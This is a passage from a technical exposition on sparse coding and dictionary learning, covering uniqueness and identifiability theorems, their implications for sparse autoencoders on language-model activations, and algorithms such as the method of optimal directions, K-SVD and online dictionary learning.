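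For the three atoms, δ is 0.5 at order 2. This is below 1, so one-atom codes are unique. It is also above 0.414, so this theorem does not guarantee that basis pursuit finds them, although the coherence theorem does. At order 3, δ is 1 because the code (1, 1, 1) maps to zero, so two-atom codes have no guarantee of uniqueness or of recovery by basis pursuit.

### Why the sign of the weights matters

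All of these theorems allow negative weights. If weights must be non-negative, t cannot be below zero, so (1, 0.5, 0) is the only two-atom code for y. With this dictionary, no signal has more than one non-negative two-atom code. Two different exact codes for the same signal differ by the same number added to all three weights, so if both are non-negative, the larger one uses all three atoms. Requiring non-negative weights therefore raises the number of atoms a code can use and still be guaranteed unique from one to two.

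The spark theorem counts all the non-zero entries of x − x′ together. For non-negative codes, the positive entries must come from x and the negative entries from x′. Two codes with k atoms each can therefore collide only if some vanishing sum of atoms has at most k positive and at most k negative weights. The vanishing sum of the three atoms has weights (1, 1, 1), so it causes no collision until k = 3. Shi and colleagues note that activating all three equally then gives the same vector as activating none, so no decoder can tell the two codes apart. The exact recovery condition also becomes easier to meet, because basis pursuit now only needs the signed sum of the weights to be below 1, and for atom 3 that sum is −2.

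The difference between signed and non-negative codes is clearest when two atoms point in opposite directions, as two features sometimes did in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Such a pair has coherence 1 and spark 2, so the theorems for signed codes do not guarantee uniqueness even when only one atom is active. If the weights are non-negative and the two atoms are not active together, the sign of the activation along their shared line shows which one is active.

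In 2005 Donoho and Tanner gave a geometric criterion. Take the smallest convex solid containing the atoms and the origin. If every set of k atoms spans a face of this solid, then any non-negative code with at most k atoms has the smallest sum of weights among all non-negative codes for its signal, and linear programming finds it. The converse also holds. The three atoms form a triangle around the origin, and each pair spans an edge, so the criterion gives k = 2.

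Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky (2008) proved a stronger kind of uniqueness, in which a sufficiently sparse non-negative code is the signal's only non-negative code, sparse or not. Their result requires a direction that has a positive inner product with every atom. The three atoms sum to zero, so they have no such direction, and y has infinitely many non-negative codes, one for each t ≥ 0. A dictionary with two opposite atoms fails the requirement for the same reason. Sparse autoencoders normally use non-negative codes, so the theorems for signed codes may understate how many atoms can be active while an activation still determines its code, but non-negativity cannot generally replace sparsity.

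### The numbers for a language model

Gemma-2-2B has activations with d = 2,304, and a typical dictionary for it has m = 16,384 atoms. Even the best possible dictionary of this size has some coherence. The squared entries of DᵀD add up to at least m²/d, because its eigenvalues sum to m and at most d of them are non-zero. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves at least m(m − d)/d for the m(m − 1) inner products between different atoms. The largest squared inner product is at least their average, so

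μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))).

This lower limit on coherence is called the Welch bound. The three atoms meet it exactly, with a coherence of 0.5. For the language model, the bound is 0.0193, so the coherence condition allows at most 26 active atoms.

| Property | Dictionary with d = 2,304 and m = 16,384 | Largest k it covers | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | Random: spark 2,305 | 1,152, for uniqueness without noise | Search through sets of atoms |
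| Coherence | Best conceivable: 0.0193 | 26, for uniqueness and recovery | One matrix product |
| Coherence | Random: about 0.12 | 4, for uniqueness and recovery | One matrix product |
| RIP | Random | About 750 if C were 1; proven values are lower | Search through sets of atoms |

Learned dictionaries are probably more coherent than random ones. In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026) scaled the classical K-SVD algorithm up to language models and found that it produces highly coherent dictionaries by default. One pair of atoms with an inner product of 1/3 is enough to reduce the coherence guarantee to a single active atom. Adding dimensions helps only slowly, because the guaranteed k grows with the square root of d. Templeton and colleagues reported fewer than 300 active atoms on an average token. For the guarantee to cover 300 active atoms, even an ideal dictionary with many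 more atoms than dimensions would need roughly 360,000 dimensions.

Coherence can prove recovery only up to 26 nonzero coefficients, but recovery may still succeed at 27 or more. The random dictionary in the table shows how far the actual limit can exceed the one coherence proves. For a trained dictionary, however, coherence is the only condition that is easy to check, and it guarantees almost nothing at realistic sparsity.

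Activations are also unlikely to be exact sparse sums. Tropp points out that almost no signals have an exact code of fewer than d atoms, and offers a weaker guarantee for signals without one. If k is at most 1/(3μ), the error of orthogonal matching pursuit is at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest error possible with k atoms. For the ideal dictionary above, k can be up to 17, at which point the guarantee allows an error about ten times the smallest possible.

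### Reading the code with one linear map

Basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit adapt to each input. A linear readout instead estimates each atom's weight as the inner product of y with a fixed probe vector for that atom, which takes much less computation. But it can fail even with two features. Shi and colleagues consider two rarely active, non-negative features stored in opposite directions on a line. Every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, whereas a ReLU leaves almost none unexplained as the features become rarer. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) therefore distinguishes linear from non-linear superposition by the decoder that a feature needs.

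*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives bounds on the width d that a linear readout needs to estimate every weight to within ε, for every code with up to k active atoms and weights between −1 and 1. The upper bound uses the atoms as probes. Each active atom then changes the estimate of any other atom's weight by at most the coherence μ, and k active atoms change it by at most kμ, so μ = ε/k is low enough. Random dictionaries reach that coherence when d is of order k² log(m)/ε².

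The lower bound shows that choosing better probes cannot reduce d much, since d must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) · log(m/k). The inner products of all probes with all atoms form an m by m matrix whose diagonal entries must be close to 1 but whose rank is at most d. By a theorem of Alon, a low-rank matrix of this kind has some large entries off the diagonal, and the same holds for every sufficiently large subset of the atoms. A counting argument then shows that some probe responds noticeably to at least 2k other atoms. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so activating these k atoms together pushes the estimate off by more than ε.

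Adding a bias and an increasing activation function, as a sparse autoencoder's encoder does, does not change this growth rate when the task is to detect which features are on. Both preserve the order of the readouts across inputs, so any cut-off applied after them corresponds to a cut-off before them.

Low coherence is sufficient for a linear readout but not necessary. The paper constructs dictionaries whose atoms are nearly parallel because they share a large common component. A linear readout can still decode these dictionaries with probes that are perpendicular to that component, as long as each probe is nearly perpendicular to the other atoms. However, the probes must be long relative to the atoms, which amplifies noise.

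Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare the two kinds of recovery for a million features (m), with 100 active at once (k). With constants dropped, k log(m/k) gives about 920 dimensions for sparse optimisation, and the lower-bound formula gives about 20,000 for a linear readout. A typical width of 4,096 lies between them. The theorem does not prove the figure of 20,000, because at this k and a tolerance of 0.5 it applies only above 20 million features. A companion result for on/off features is stated for k below √m, which would include this case, but its proof uses Alon's theorem in a way that needs about 4 million features. With ten active features, the main theorem applies, and the formulas give about 115 dimensions for sparse optimisation and 500 for a linear readout.

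The quadratic growth also comes from requiring one readout to work for every combination of active features. Vompa requires only that it work with high probability for any given combination, when the atoms are random. A width of order k log m is then enough, which is the same growth in k as for sparse optimisation, but the constants are large. Without noise, and with a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's bound for a million features with 100 active is about 15,000 dimensions. At a width of 4,096, with every active weight equal to 1, the interference on an inactive feature has a standard deviation of about 0.16. Roughly 700 inactive features would then read above 0.5, compared with the 100 that are active.

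## When data determine the atoms up to order and scale

In dictionary learning, D is unknown, and other dictionaries may fit the data equally well. Some of them differ from D only in the order and scale of their atoms, which is harmless. The theorems in this section give conditions under which every dictionary that fits the data equally well differs from D only in these ways.

### Harmless and harmful changes

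Let P be a matrix that reorders the entries of a code, and S a diagonal matrix that multiplies each entry by its own non-zero number. Then

Dx = (D S⁻¹ Pᵀ)(P S x),

because Pᵀ undoes P and S⁻¹ undoes S. The dictionary in the first bracket has the atoms of D in a new order, each divided by its number. The code in the second bracket has the weights in the same new order, each multiplied by its number. Every data vector stays the same, and so does the number of non-zero weights. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, therefore define a sparse coding as unique if these are the only possible changes. This is what "identifiable up to permutation and scaling" means.

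Fixing the length of every atom at 1 removes the ambiguity in scale except for the sign, since an atom and its opposite have the same length. Requiring non-negative codes removes the sign ambiguity too, because flipping an atom would make its weights negative. The order remains ambiguous under any criterion that treats all atoms alike, because reordering changes neither the error nor the sparsity. For three atoms of length 1, that leaves 48 equivalent dictionaries with signed codes (6 orders times 8 choices of sign) and 6 with non-negative codes. An order has to come from outside the data, as in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), which builds one into the training of sparse autoencoders.

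Without sparsity there are also harmful changes. For any invertible m by m matrix W,

Dx = (D W⁻¹)(W x),

so a dictionary of arbitrary mixtures of the atoms fits just as well. With three atoms, W has nine free numbers, and only three of them are harmless scale factors. As Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, point out, an overcomplete dictionary adds still more freedom, because any vector that D maps to zero can be added to x first. A perfect reconstruction is therefore no evidence at all about the atoms.

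Sparsity helps determine the atoms because Wx usually has many more non-zero entries than x. Hillar and Sommer prove that, for k below m, the only invertible matrices that map every code with at most k non-zero entries to another such code are those that reorder and rescale the entries. But a dataset contains only some of the possible codes, and another dictionary needs to give sparse codes only for that data. The data therefore determine the atoms only if they contain enough different codes.

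### Independence instead of sparsity

Independent component analysis is an older method for separating mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones. It uses the same equation and must rule out the same mixtures W. In its standard form, it has as many components as dimensions and assumes the entries of x are statistically independent. Comon showed in 1994 that the components are then identifiable up to order and scale, provided at most one has a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

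Two independent Gaussian entries of equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so the original axes cannot be recovered from the data. But two independent entries spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square, and its sides reveal the axes even though none of the samples is sparse.

Sparse data can determine the atoms even when the independence assumption fails. If every sample contains exactly one atom, the entries of x are strongly dependent, since one non-zero entry forces all the others to be zero. But the samples then lie on m lines through the origin, and each line gives the direction of one atom. There can be more lines than dimensions, so this also works for overcomplete dictionaries. It needs only finitely many samples, whereas the classical theorems on independent components concern the whole distribution.

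### Finding atoms where subspaces meet

When each sample uses only one atom, m samples are enough to determine m atoms, one for each. A rival dictionary must also represent every sample as a multiple of a single atom. Samples from different true atoms are not parallel, so each needs its own rival atom. If the rival has at most m atoms, each must therefore be a multiple of a different true atom. Without that limit, the rival could contain every sample as an atom.

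With three linearly independent atoms in three dimensions and two atoms used per sample, the samples lie on three planes through the origin, one for each pair of atoms. Any two of these planes meet in a line that contains the atom their pairs share. Another dictionary of three atoms also has three planes. If the data force these to be the same planes, its atoms must lie on the same lines as the true ones.

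Hillar and Sommer extended this argument to any k below m. Write C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k atoms out of m. Their theorem has three conditions:

- No two codes with at most k atoms give the same signal. For m of at least 2k, this means that the spark exceeds 2k.
- Every set of k atoms is the support of at least k · C(m, k) samples.
- Any k samples with the same support are linearly independent.

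The rival may be any dictionary of m atoms that fits all the samples exactly with at most k atoms each. The proof has three steps:

1. Take the k · C(m, k) samples on one true support. The rival has only C(m, k) supports to divide them among, so at least k of these samples have the same rival support.
2. Those k samples are independent, so they span the same k-dimensional subspace as the k true atoms. The k rival atoms must span it too. Every true support therefore has a matching rival support with the same span, and different true supports have different matches.
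3. Take two rival supports that share k − 1 atoms. Their spans overlap in at least k − 1 dimensions. The spark condition limits the overlap of the two matching true spans to the span of the atoms they share, so the true supports also share k − 1 atoms, with the same span. Sets of k − 1 atoms therefore match, and repeating the step leads down to single atoms.

Once the atoms match, the spark condition makes the codes match too.

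Five years earlier, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, had proved uniqueness with only k + 1 samples per support, but under more conditions, which Hillar and Sommer list. Every code must use exactly k atoms, and the k + 1 samples on a support must span k dimensions. Any k + 1 samples that do not all share a support must span k + 1 dimensions, which rules out coincidences such as three samples from different planes lying on a common plane. The rival codes must also meet these conditions, and the rival dictionary must satisfy the spark condition. Cohen and Gillis (2019), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, object that ruling out such coincidences basically assumes uniqueness from the start.

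Hillar and Sommer dropped the conditions on the rival but needed many more samples. They also showed that if the weights are random, k + 1 samples per support are enough with probability one. With random weights, a rival support almost never covers more than k samples unless they all come from one true support, so it covers at most k + 1. Since there are no more rival supports than true ones, covering all the samples requires each rival support to cover exactly one true support's samples.

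Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment with photographs that illustrates the theorem. A random matrix compressed patches of 16 by 16 pixels to half their size, and a dictionary was learned from the compressed patches. The learned atoms looked like noise, but correlating the learned codes with the original patches recovered the edge-like atoms that dictionary learning finds in uncompressed photographs. They conclude that visible structure in the atoms should not be the only criterion of success.

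The three atoms in the plane from the earlier sections fail these conditions when samples use two atoms. Any two non-parallel atoms span the plane, so any dictionary containing such a pair fits the data. Requiring non-negative codes makes each sample's two-atom code unique once the atoms are known, as the last section showed, but it does not identify the atoms. Any three atoms whose directions surround the origin divide the plane into three wedges, and every point is a non-negative sum of the two atoms that border its wedge, so any such trio fits the data. Minimising the total number of non-zero weights could still identify the true atoms if enough samples contained only one atom, since a different dictionary would need two atoms for most of those samples.

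### Atoms that never occur apart

Real data are unlikely to contain every combination of k atoms. Some missing combinations make no difference, but others leave atoms undetermined no matter how many samples there are.

If atoms 1 and 2 always occur together, with weights that vary independently, the data determine only the plane they span, and any other two directions in that plane fit equally well. With atoms (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the sample (2, 1, 0) has weights 2 and 1. With the alternative atoms (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0), it has weights of about 2.12 and 0.71, and still uses two atoms. Requiring non-negative codes rules out some alternatives but not all, because any pair of atoms further apart than the true pair, with the true pair between them, still gives positive weights. If the two weights instead keep a fixed ratio, a single merged atom can replace both. This makes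 the codes sparser, so choosing the sparsest codes leads to a dictionary that contains neither true atom.

It is also a problem if only one of the two atoms depends on the other. Suppose that an atom for elephants occurs only together with an atom for animals, while the animal atom also occurs alone. The samples without elephants fix the animal atom. But adding c times the animal atom to the elephant atom changes nothing if the code compensates:

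a · animal + b · elephant = (a − cb) · animal + b · (elephant + c · animal).

No sample needs more atoms than before, so the elephant atom can be replaced by any vector in the plane that is not on the animal atom's line. If c is negative, all the weights also stay non-negative. If elephants always come with a fixed ratio of a to b, setting c to that ratio removes the animal atom from every elephant sample, which makes the rival dictionary's codes sparser than the true ones. Sparse autoencoders show a similar effect, called feature absorption, which a later section covers.

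Independent component analysis excludes both situations by assumption. Dictionary learning needs much less, because in principle a few samples in which the atoms occur apart are enough. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, made this precise with the singleton intersection property, which requires that, for each atom, all the supports containing it have only that atom in common. The property fails exactly when some atom never occurs without another. The sliding construction then gives a rival dictionary, so exact data can determine the atoms up to order and scale only if the property holds.

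Their theorem requires a collection of supports with this property in which every atom belongs to the same number r of supports. The atoms in the union of any two of these supports must be linearly independent. Each support must also have more than (k − 1) · C(m′, k) samples, any k of which are linearly independent, where m′ is the number of atoms in the rival dictionary.

A small fraction of the possible supports can be enough to determine the atoms up to order and scale. For example, if 100 atoms are arranged in a 10 by 10 grid and each sample uses the ten atoms of one row or one column, only 20 of the roughly 17 trillion possible ten-atom supports occur. These 20 supports have the singleton intersection property because each atom is the only one common to its row and its column.

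The theorem also covers noise. If ε is small enough and another dictionary with m atoms fits every noiseless signal to within ε, then after reordering and rescaling, each of its atoms lies within a constant times ε of the true one. The constant can be large when the subspaces meet at small angles or when the samples on a support are nearly dependent. Garfinkle and Hillar give a formula for the constant but know of no fast way to compute it in general.

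If the rival has too many atoms, the theorem still guarantees at least m − (r − 1)(m′ − m) of the true ones, as long as m′(r − 1) is below mr. In the grid r is 2, so a learner who assumes 110 atoms instead of 100 recovers at least 90 true atoms. This matters for language models, where nobody knows the right number. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a different result, that the minimal set of features explaining the data can be identified when the number of features is unknown. In that set, two features that always occurred in a fixed ratio would merge into one.

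Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem shows that data can determine a dictionary even when some signals have more than one sparse code. Their example has five perpendicular atoms in five dimensions and a sixth, unnormalised atom equal to atom 1 + atom 3 + atom 5. The six atoms are arranged in order around a circle, and each sample combines two neighbours. The data determine all six atoms up to order and scale, although atom 6 minus atom 1 equals atom 3 plus atom 5, which gives this signal two two-atom codes. Only the first can be a sample's true code, because atoms 6 and 1 are neighbours on the circle and atoms 3 and 5 are not.

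*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two sparse autoencoders using a similar condition on unions of two supports that actually occur. Under the paper's assumptions, the two autoencoders' atoms nearly agree up to order and sign, and their codes differ by an amount proportional to the reconstruction error. A later section covers how closely real training runs agree.

The spark condition alone does not make the atoms unique. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* cites a result that if a sparse autoencoder keeps only the k largest latents and reconstructs its inputs perfectly with exactly k of them, its dictionary has a spark above 2k. The paper takes this to guarantee unique features, but a spark above 2k only makes the codes unique for a given dictionary. The elephant atom can slide however high the spark is, so whether the atoms are unique also depends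 on which supports occur.

### How many samples the theorems need

The number of samples required grows quickly because, in most of the theorems, it depends on the number of possible supports, or sets of atoms active together. Ten atoms with three active at a time give C(10, 3) = 120 supports. The table compares this case with the three planes.

| Theorem | Number of samples | m = 3, k = 2 | m = 10, k = 3 |
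|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues, no coincidences | (k + 1) · C(m, k) | 9 | 480 |
| Hillar and Sommer, random weights | (k + 1) · C(m, k) | 9 | 480 |
| Hillar and Sommer, any k samples on a support independent | k · C(m, k)² | 18 | 43,200 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, m overlapping supports | m(k − 1) · C(m, k) + m | 12 | 2,410 |
| Cohen and Gillis, only if m ≤ d | at least m/(m − k) · (⌊m(m − 2)/(m − k)⌋ + 1) | 12 | 18 |

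The figure of 480 assumes that the supports are chosen so that each of the 120 occurs exactly four times. If the supports are random, it takes about 1,300 samples before every one has probably occurred at least four times.

For a dictionary of 4,096 atoms with ten active, even k + 1 samples per support would mean about 4 × 10³⁰ samples. Bricken and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on 8 × 10⁹ activation vectors. The atoms may still be identifiable, because the theorems give sufficient numbers of samples and nobody knows how many are necessary. The proofs allow for the worst case, in which the samples are spread over a rival dictionary's supports in the least favorable way. In simulations with small collections of supports, Garfinkle and Hillar found that the probability of success approached one with a small fraction of the samples their theorem requires.

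Cohen and Gillis avoid counting supports when the dictionary is complete, that is, when its atoms are linearly independent and there are therefore at most d of them. Leaving out one atom at a time gives only m hyperplanes, each spanned by the remaining m − 1 atoms, and together these hyperplanes determine the atoms. The theorem requires more than m(m − 2)/(m − k) samples on each hyperplane, and any m − 1 of those samples must be linearly independent.

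The proof counts the samples on one true hyperplane. In a rival code, each of these samples has at least m − k zeros and so lies on at least m − k rival hyperplanes. If no rival hyperplane coincides with the true one, each contains at most m − 2 of these samples, since m − 1 independent samples would make the two hyperplanes equal. The true hyperplane then contains at most m(m − 2)/(m − k) samples, so if it contains more, it must coincide with a rival hyperplane.

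For the three planes, this means four samples on each. Three are not always enough, contrary to a theorem that Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki published in 2005. Cohen and Gillis's counterexample can be built from two sets of three planes through the origin. Each plane in one set meets each plane in the other in a line, giving nine lines. If one sample is on each line, every sample lies on a plane from both sets, so the dictionary for either set fits all nine samples with two atoms per sample. Random samples would almost never be arranged this way.

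Another arrangement of nine samples does determine the atoms. Four samples lie on one plane, three on another and two on the last, with none on an intersection. Any other plane contains at most one of the four samples, so three other planes cannot cover them, and every solution must include the plane with four samples. The remaining two planes cannot cover the group of three unless one of them is the plane that group lies on. The last two samples then determine the third plane.

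If a constant share of the weights is zero, the number of samples that Cohen and Gillis need grows only in proportion to m. But their argument does not extend to overcomplete dictionaries, because after one atom is removed, the remaining atoms usually still span the whole space. Knowing that a sample omits one atom therefore does not restrict where the sample can lie.

### Minimising volume

Another group of theorems uses a criterion based on volume instead of the count of non-zero weights. In *BLISS*, Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026) restate a result that Hu and Huang published in 2023 for complete dictionaries. The volume of a square dictionary is the volume of the box whose edges are the atoms. The method minimises this volume over exact factorisations in which each atom's absolute weights sum to at most 1 across all samples. This limit fixes the scale instead of requiring unit-length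 atoms.

Let X be the matrix whose columns are the true codes, scaled so that the absolute entries in each atom's row add up to exactly 1. Any rival has codes WX and dictionary DW⁻¹. Hu and Huang's sufficient scattering condition requires that, for every row vector w, the absolute entries of wX add up to at least the length of w, with equality only if w has at most one non-zero entry. Since the rival's row totals cannot exceed 1, every row of W has length at most 1. By Hadamard's inequality, the determinant of W is then at most 1 in absolute value. The rival dictionary's volume is the original volume divided by this absolute value, so it cannot be smaller than the original. The two volumes are equal only if every row of W has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so that the rival differs only in order and sign.

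Dense Gaussian codes fail this condition because, on average, the total for wX equals the length of w, whichever direction w points. Independent component analysis fails on Gaussian sources because of the same rotational symmetry. According to Sun and Huang, a complete dictionary can be determined from a number of random sparse samples proportional to m log m.

Sun and Huang set out to extend the method to overcomplete dictionaries. Their criterion is a weighted sum of the atoms' totals plus half the logarithm of the determinant of DDᵀ, a measure of volume that is still defined when m exceeds d. One theorem covers identifiability of the dictionary, and a corollary adds the codes if basis pursuit can recover them. They state a sample count of order (m²/d) log(m²/d), with no combinatorial factor. In a test with d = 10, 20 atoms, five active per sample and 200 samples, their algorithm recovered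 the dictionary with a total squared error of about 10⁻⁸. For this test, the formula (k + 1) · C(m, k) gives 93,024 samples.

However, the theorem has a condition that is too strong to be useful, because for an overcomplete dictionary the condition as stated can hold only if no two atoms ever occur in the same sample. If we multiply each sample by a number between −1 and 1 and add up one atom's resulting weights over all samples, the total reaches its maximum only if, wherever the atom's original weight is non-zero, the number is 1 or −1 and matches the sign of that weight. For any two atoms, the condition requires one choice of numbers that brings both totals to their maxima, and another that brings one to its maximum and the other to its minimum. If a sample contained both atoms, their original weights would need equal signs for the first choice and opposite signs for the second, which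 is impossible.

The stated number of samples for codes with several atoms does not follow either. The proof uses the condition only for the true dictionary, a much weaker requirement, so a corrected theorem may be possible. For now, the experiment is better evidence for the criterion than the theorem is.

### Uniqueness without a method

All these theorems assume that a solution has already been found. If a dictionary and its codes fit the data with at most k atoms per sample, or reach the minimum of the volume criterion, they are the true dictionary and codes up to order and scale. Hillar and Sommer explicitly leave open the question of when an algorithm converges to such a solution. Sun and Huang note that their problem is NP-hard and that no known algorithm is guaranteed to find its optimum.

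Cohen and Gillis give a procedure that always succeeds under their conditions. It tests groups of samples until it finds the groups whose samples lie on a common hyperplane. For ten atoms, three of them active, each group has 12 samples, and 1,000 samples contain about 2 × 10²⁷ such groups.

Confirming that a proposed solution is unique can be hard as well. Garfinkle and Hillar note that their conditions can be checked directly on the proposed dictionary and codes, and that meeting them proves uniqueness up to the noise. But there is no known efficient way to check them in general, since even testing the spark condition is NP-hard. Failing the check would not show that another solution exists, because most of the conditions are only known to be sufficient.

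Practical algorithms often stop at a dictionary that fits the data less well than the best one. Garfinkle and Hillar's noise bound applies to such a dictionary only if its codes are sparse enough and its error on every sample is below their limit. Some samples can exceed that limit even when the average error is low.

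## Algorithms that learn a dictionary and what is proved about them

The uniqueness theorems don't show how to find the dictionary. Practitioners use algorithms that improve D and the codes in turn. These usually work well but have almost no guarantees. Theorists have proved recovery of the dictionary under stricter conditions, often for algorithms that few people use.

### Two tractable halves

Write the N data vectors as the columns of a matrix Y and their codes as the columns of X. The l1 version of dictionary learning is then

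minimise ½‖Y − DX‖² + λ‖X‖₁ over D and X,

where the first term adds up the squared errors of all samples and the second adds up all the absolute weights. The atoms may have length at most 1. Without that limit, longer atoms and smaller weights would make the penalty as small as one likes.

An objective is convex if its value at the midpoint between two candidates is never worse than the average of its values at the two. Downhill search on a convex objective cannot get trapped in a poor solution. The joint problem isn't convex, because if D and X fit well, so do −D and −X, but their midpoint is zero, which reconstructs nothing. Non-negative codes rule out this sign flip, but swapping two atoms along with their weights still gives an equally good solution, and at the midpoint between the original and swapped solutions, both atoms equal their average.

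Each half is much easier. With D fixed, the problem splits into N separate Lasso problems, all of them convex. With X fixed, finding D is an ordinary least-squares problem. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, call it natural to alternate between the two, and most practical algorithms do this:

1. Start from some dictionary, for example m randomly chosen samples.
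2. Hold D fixed and compute a sparse code for every sample.
3. Hold the codes fixed, or at least their supports, and improve D.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective stops falling.

If the coding step and the dictionary update both reach their optimum, the objective never rises and therefore converges, though the solution may be poor. Algorithms that limit the number of atoms instead of using the l1 penalty have an NP-hard coding step. They usually approximate it with orthogonal matching pursuit, so the error can rise from one round to the next.

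### The method of optimal directions

Engan, Aase and Husøy published the method of optimal directions in 1999. It solves the dictionary step exactly. The squared error is smallest where its derivative with respect to D is zero, which gives (Y − DX)Xᵀ = 0. Solving for D,

D = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

The algorithm then rescales every atom to length 1 and computes new codes. The condition (Y − DX)Xᵀ = 0 means that the residual Y − DX is uncorrelated with every atom's weights, so changing D alone cannot reduce the error further. The formula requires inverting an m by m matrix, which is slow for large dictionaries and impossible if some atom is unused.

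### K-SVD

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published K-SVD in 2006, the same year as their uniqueness theorem. It updates one atom at a time and changes that atom's weights along with it. Let dⱼ be atom j and xʲ the j-th row of X, which lists the weight of atom j in every sample. The product DX is a sum of m terms, one per atom, so the error can be written as

Y − DX = Eⱼ − dⱼxʲ, where Eⱼ = Y − Σ dᵢxⁱ over all i ≠ j.

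Eⱼ is the part of the data that the other atoms leave unexplained. The best new atom and weights are those whose product dⱼxʲ comes closest to Eⱼ. Such a product is a matrix of rank one, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the closest matrix of rank one to any given matrix. Applied to all samples, however, it would usually give atom j a non-zero weight in every one of them. K-SVD therefore proceeds as follows:

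1. Keep only the columns of Eⱼ for samples that currently use atom j.
2. Compute the largest singular value σ of this smaller matrix, with its left and right singular vectors u and v.
3. Set atom j to u, which has length 1, and its weights in those samples to the entries of σv.

This step never makes a zero weight non-zero, though it can set a weight to zero, so the codes stay at least as sparse as before. The next atom's update uses the new values. After updating all m atoms, the algorithm recomputes the codes. If every sample used only one atom, with its weight fixed at 1, the algorithm would reduce to k-means clustering, with the atoms as cluster centres.

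A dictionary with one atom shows how the method of optimal directions and K-SVD differ. Suppose the samples are (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the atom is (1, 0). The best weights are then 2 and 1, and the total squared error is 5. The method of optimal directions keeps these weights and moves the atom to (1, 0.8), which lowers the error to 1.8. Rescaling the atom to unit length and recomputing the weights lowers it to about 1.1. K-SVD updates the atom and the weights together. The atom becomes (0.71, 0.71), both weights become 2.12, and the error falls to 1, the lowest a single atom can reach.

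K-SVD produced the word-sense dictionaries in the first section. Valentin and colleagues' version for language models comes up again in a later section.

### Online dictionary learning

Both algorithms go through the whole dataset before each change to the dictionary. Mairal and colleagues wanted to learn from millions of image patches, so they designed an algorithm that updates D after every sample or small batch. It keeps two running totals, A and B, which start at zero. For each new sample y:

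1. Compute its Lasso code x with the current dictionary.
2. Add xxᵀ to A and yxᵀ to B.
3. For each atom j in turn, compute u = dⱼ + (bⱼ − Daⱼ)/Aⱼⱼ, where aⱼ and bⱼ are the j-th columns of A and B. Set dⱼ to u, scaled down to length 1 if it is longer.

The vector bⱼ − Daⱼ is the sum, over all samples so far, of each sample's current residual times its weight on atom j. Each atom therefore moves towards the part of the samples that use it that the dictionary does not yet reconstruct. Repeating step 3 would solve the least-squares problem for all past samples under the limit on atom length, but one pass is usually enough because the dictionary changes little between samples.

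The old codes in A and B were computed with earlier dictionaries. Keeping them gives an upper bound on the true objective, since recomputing them with the current dictionary could only lower the value. Mairal and colleagues proved that the gap between the bound and the objective goes to zero as the number of samples grows. Memory use does not grow with the dataset, but A has m² entries, or about 268 million for a dictionary of 16,384 atoms.

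For the coding step, Mairal and colleagues chose LARS, which follows the Lasso solution as λ changes. Simple soft-thresholding methods worked well when atoms had low correlation but became much slower when atoms were highly correlated, as learned atoms usually are.

Their convergence theorem assumes bounded data, a unique Lasso code for every sample and an A that stays well away from singular. Under these assumptions, the algorithm approaches the set of stationary points of the objective, where no small change to the atoms gives a first-order improvement. They note that no algorithm in the literature was guaranteed to find the global optimum of this non-convex problem, but that stationary points are often good enough for tasks such as image restoration.

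### Getting stuck

A stationary point can be a wrong dictionary. Suppose that the true atoms are (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.866, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and that each sample consists of one atom, with equal numbers of samples for each. Suppose also that K-SVD starts from the atoms (0.866, 0.5, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (−0.5, 0.866, 0), with one atom allowed per sample. The first starting atom lies halfway between true atoms 1 and 2 and is the best match for the samples of both. It is already the best single direction for those two groups, so it doesn't change. The second matches true atom 3. The third is not the best match for any sample, so it never changes either. K-SVD would therefore keep this dictionary, which accounts for 83% of the data's total squared length but contains only one true atom.

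Mairal and colleagues describe the common remedy of replacing unused atoms with randomly chosen training samples. If the replacement here comes from true atom 1, it takes over that atom's samples, and the merged atom then moves onto true atom 2. If it comes from true atom 3, the dictionary has two copies of that atom and is still stuck. The remedy therefore works with probability two-thirds.

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, found that K-SVD and online learning could both end in a local optimum, even on relatively sparse problems and when they kept the best result from five random starts of each algorithm. They tested the algorithms on noiseless data generated from known random square dictionaries of 10 to 60 atoms, with 1 to 10 atoms active per sample.

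### The true dictionary as a local minimum

Any objective should at least have the true dictionary as a local minimum, so that no small change to the atoms lowers the objective. In 2010 Gribonval and Schnass began studying whether this holds for the l1 norm. They assumed a square, invertible dictionary and no noise, so each candidate dictionary gives every sample exactly one code, and the objective is the total l1 norm of these codes. In their model, each atom is active independently with probability p, and active weights are Gaussian.

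Two atoms are enough to show what competes in this objective. Let their inner product be μ, here a positive number, and tilt atom 2 slightly away from atom 1 by subtracting ε times atom 1 from it. A sample with weights a and b can be rewritten as

a · atom 1 + b · atom 2 = (a + εb) · atom 1 + b · (atom 2 − ε · atom 1).

The tilted vector has length of about 1 − εμ. Rescaling it to length 1 reduces its weight, which lowers the l1 norm by εμ|b|. But atom 1 now has the weight a + εb. If it was inactive, this adds ε|b| to the norm. If it was active, the change is as likely to lower |a| as to raise it, because the signs are random, and the average effect is zero to first order. The expected change is therefore

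ε|b| · (1 − p − μ).

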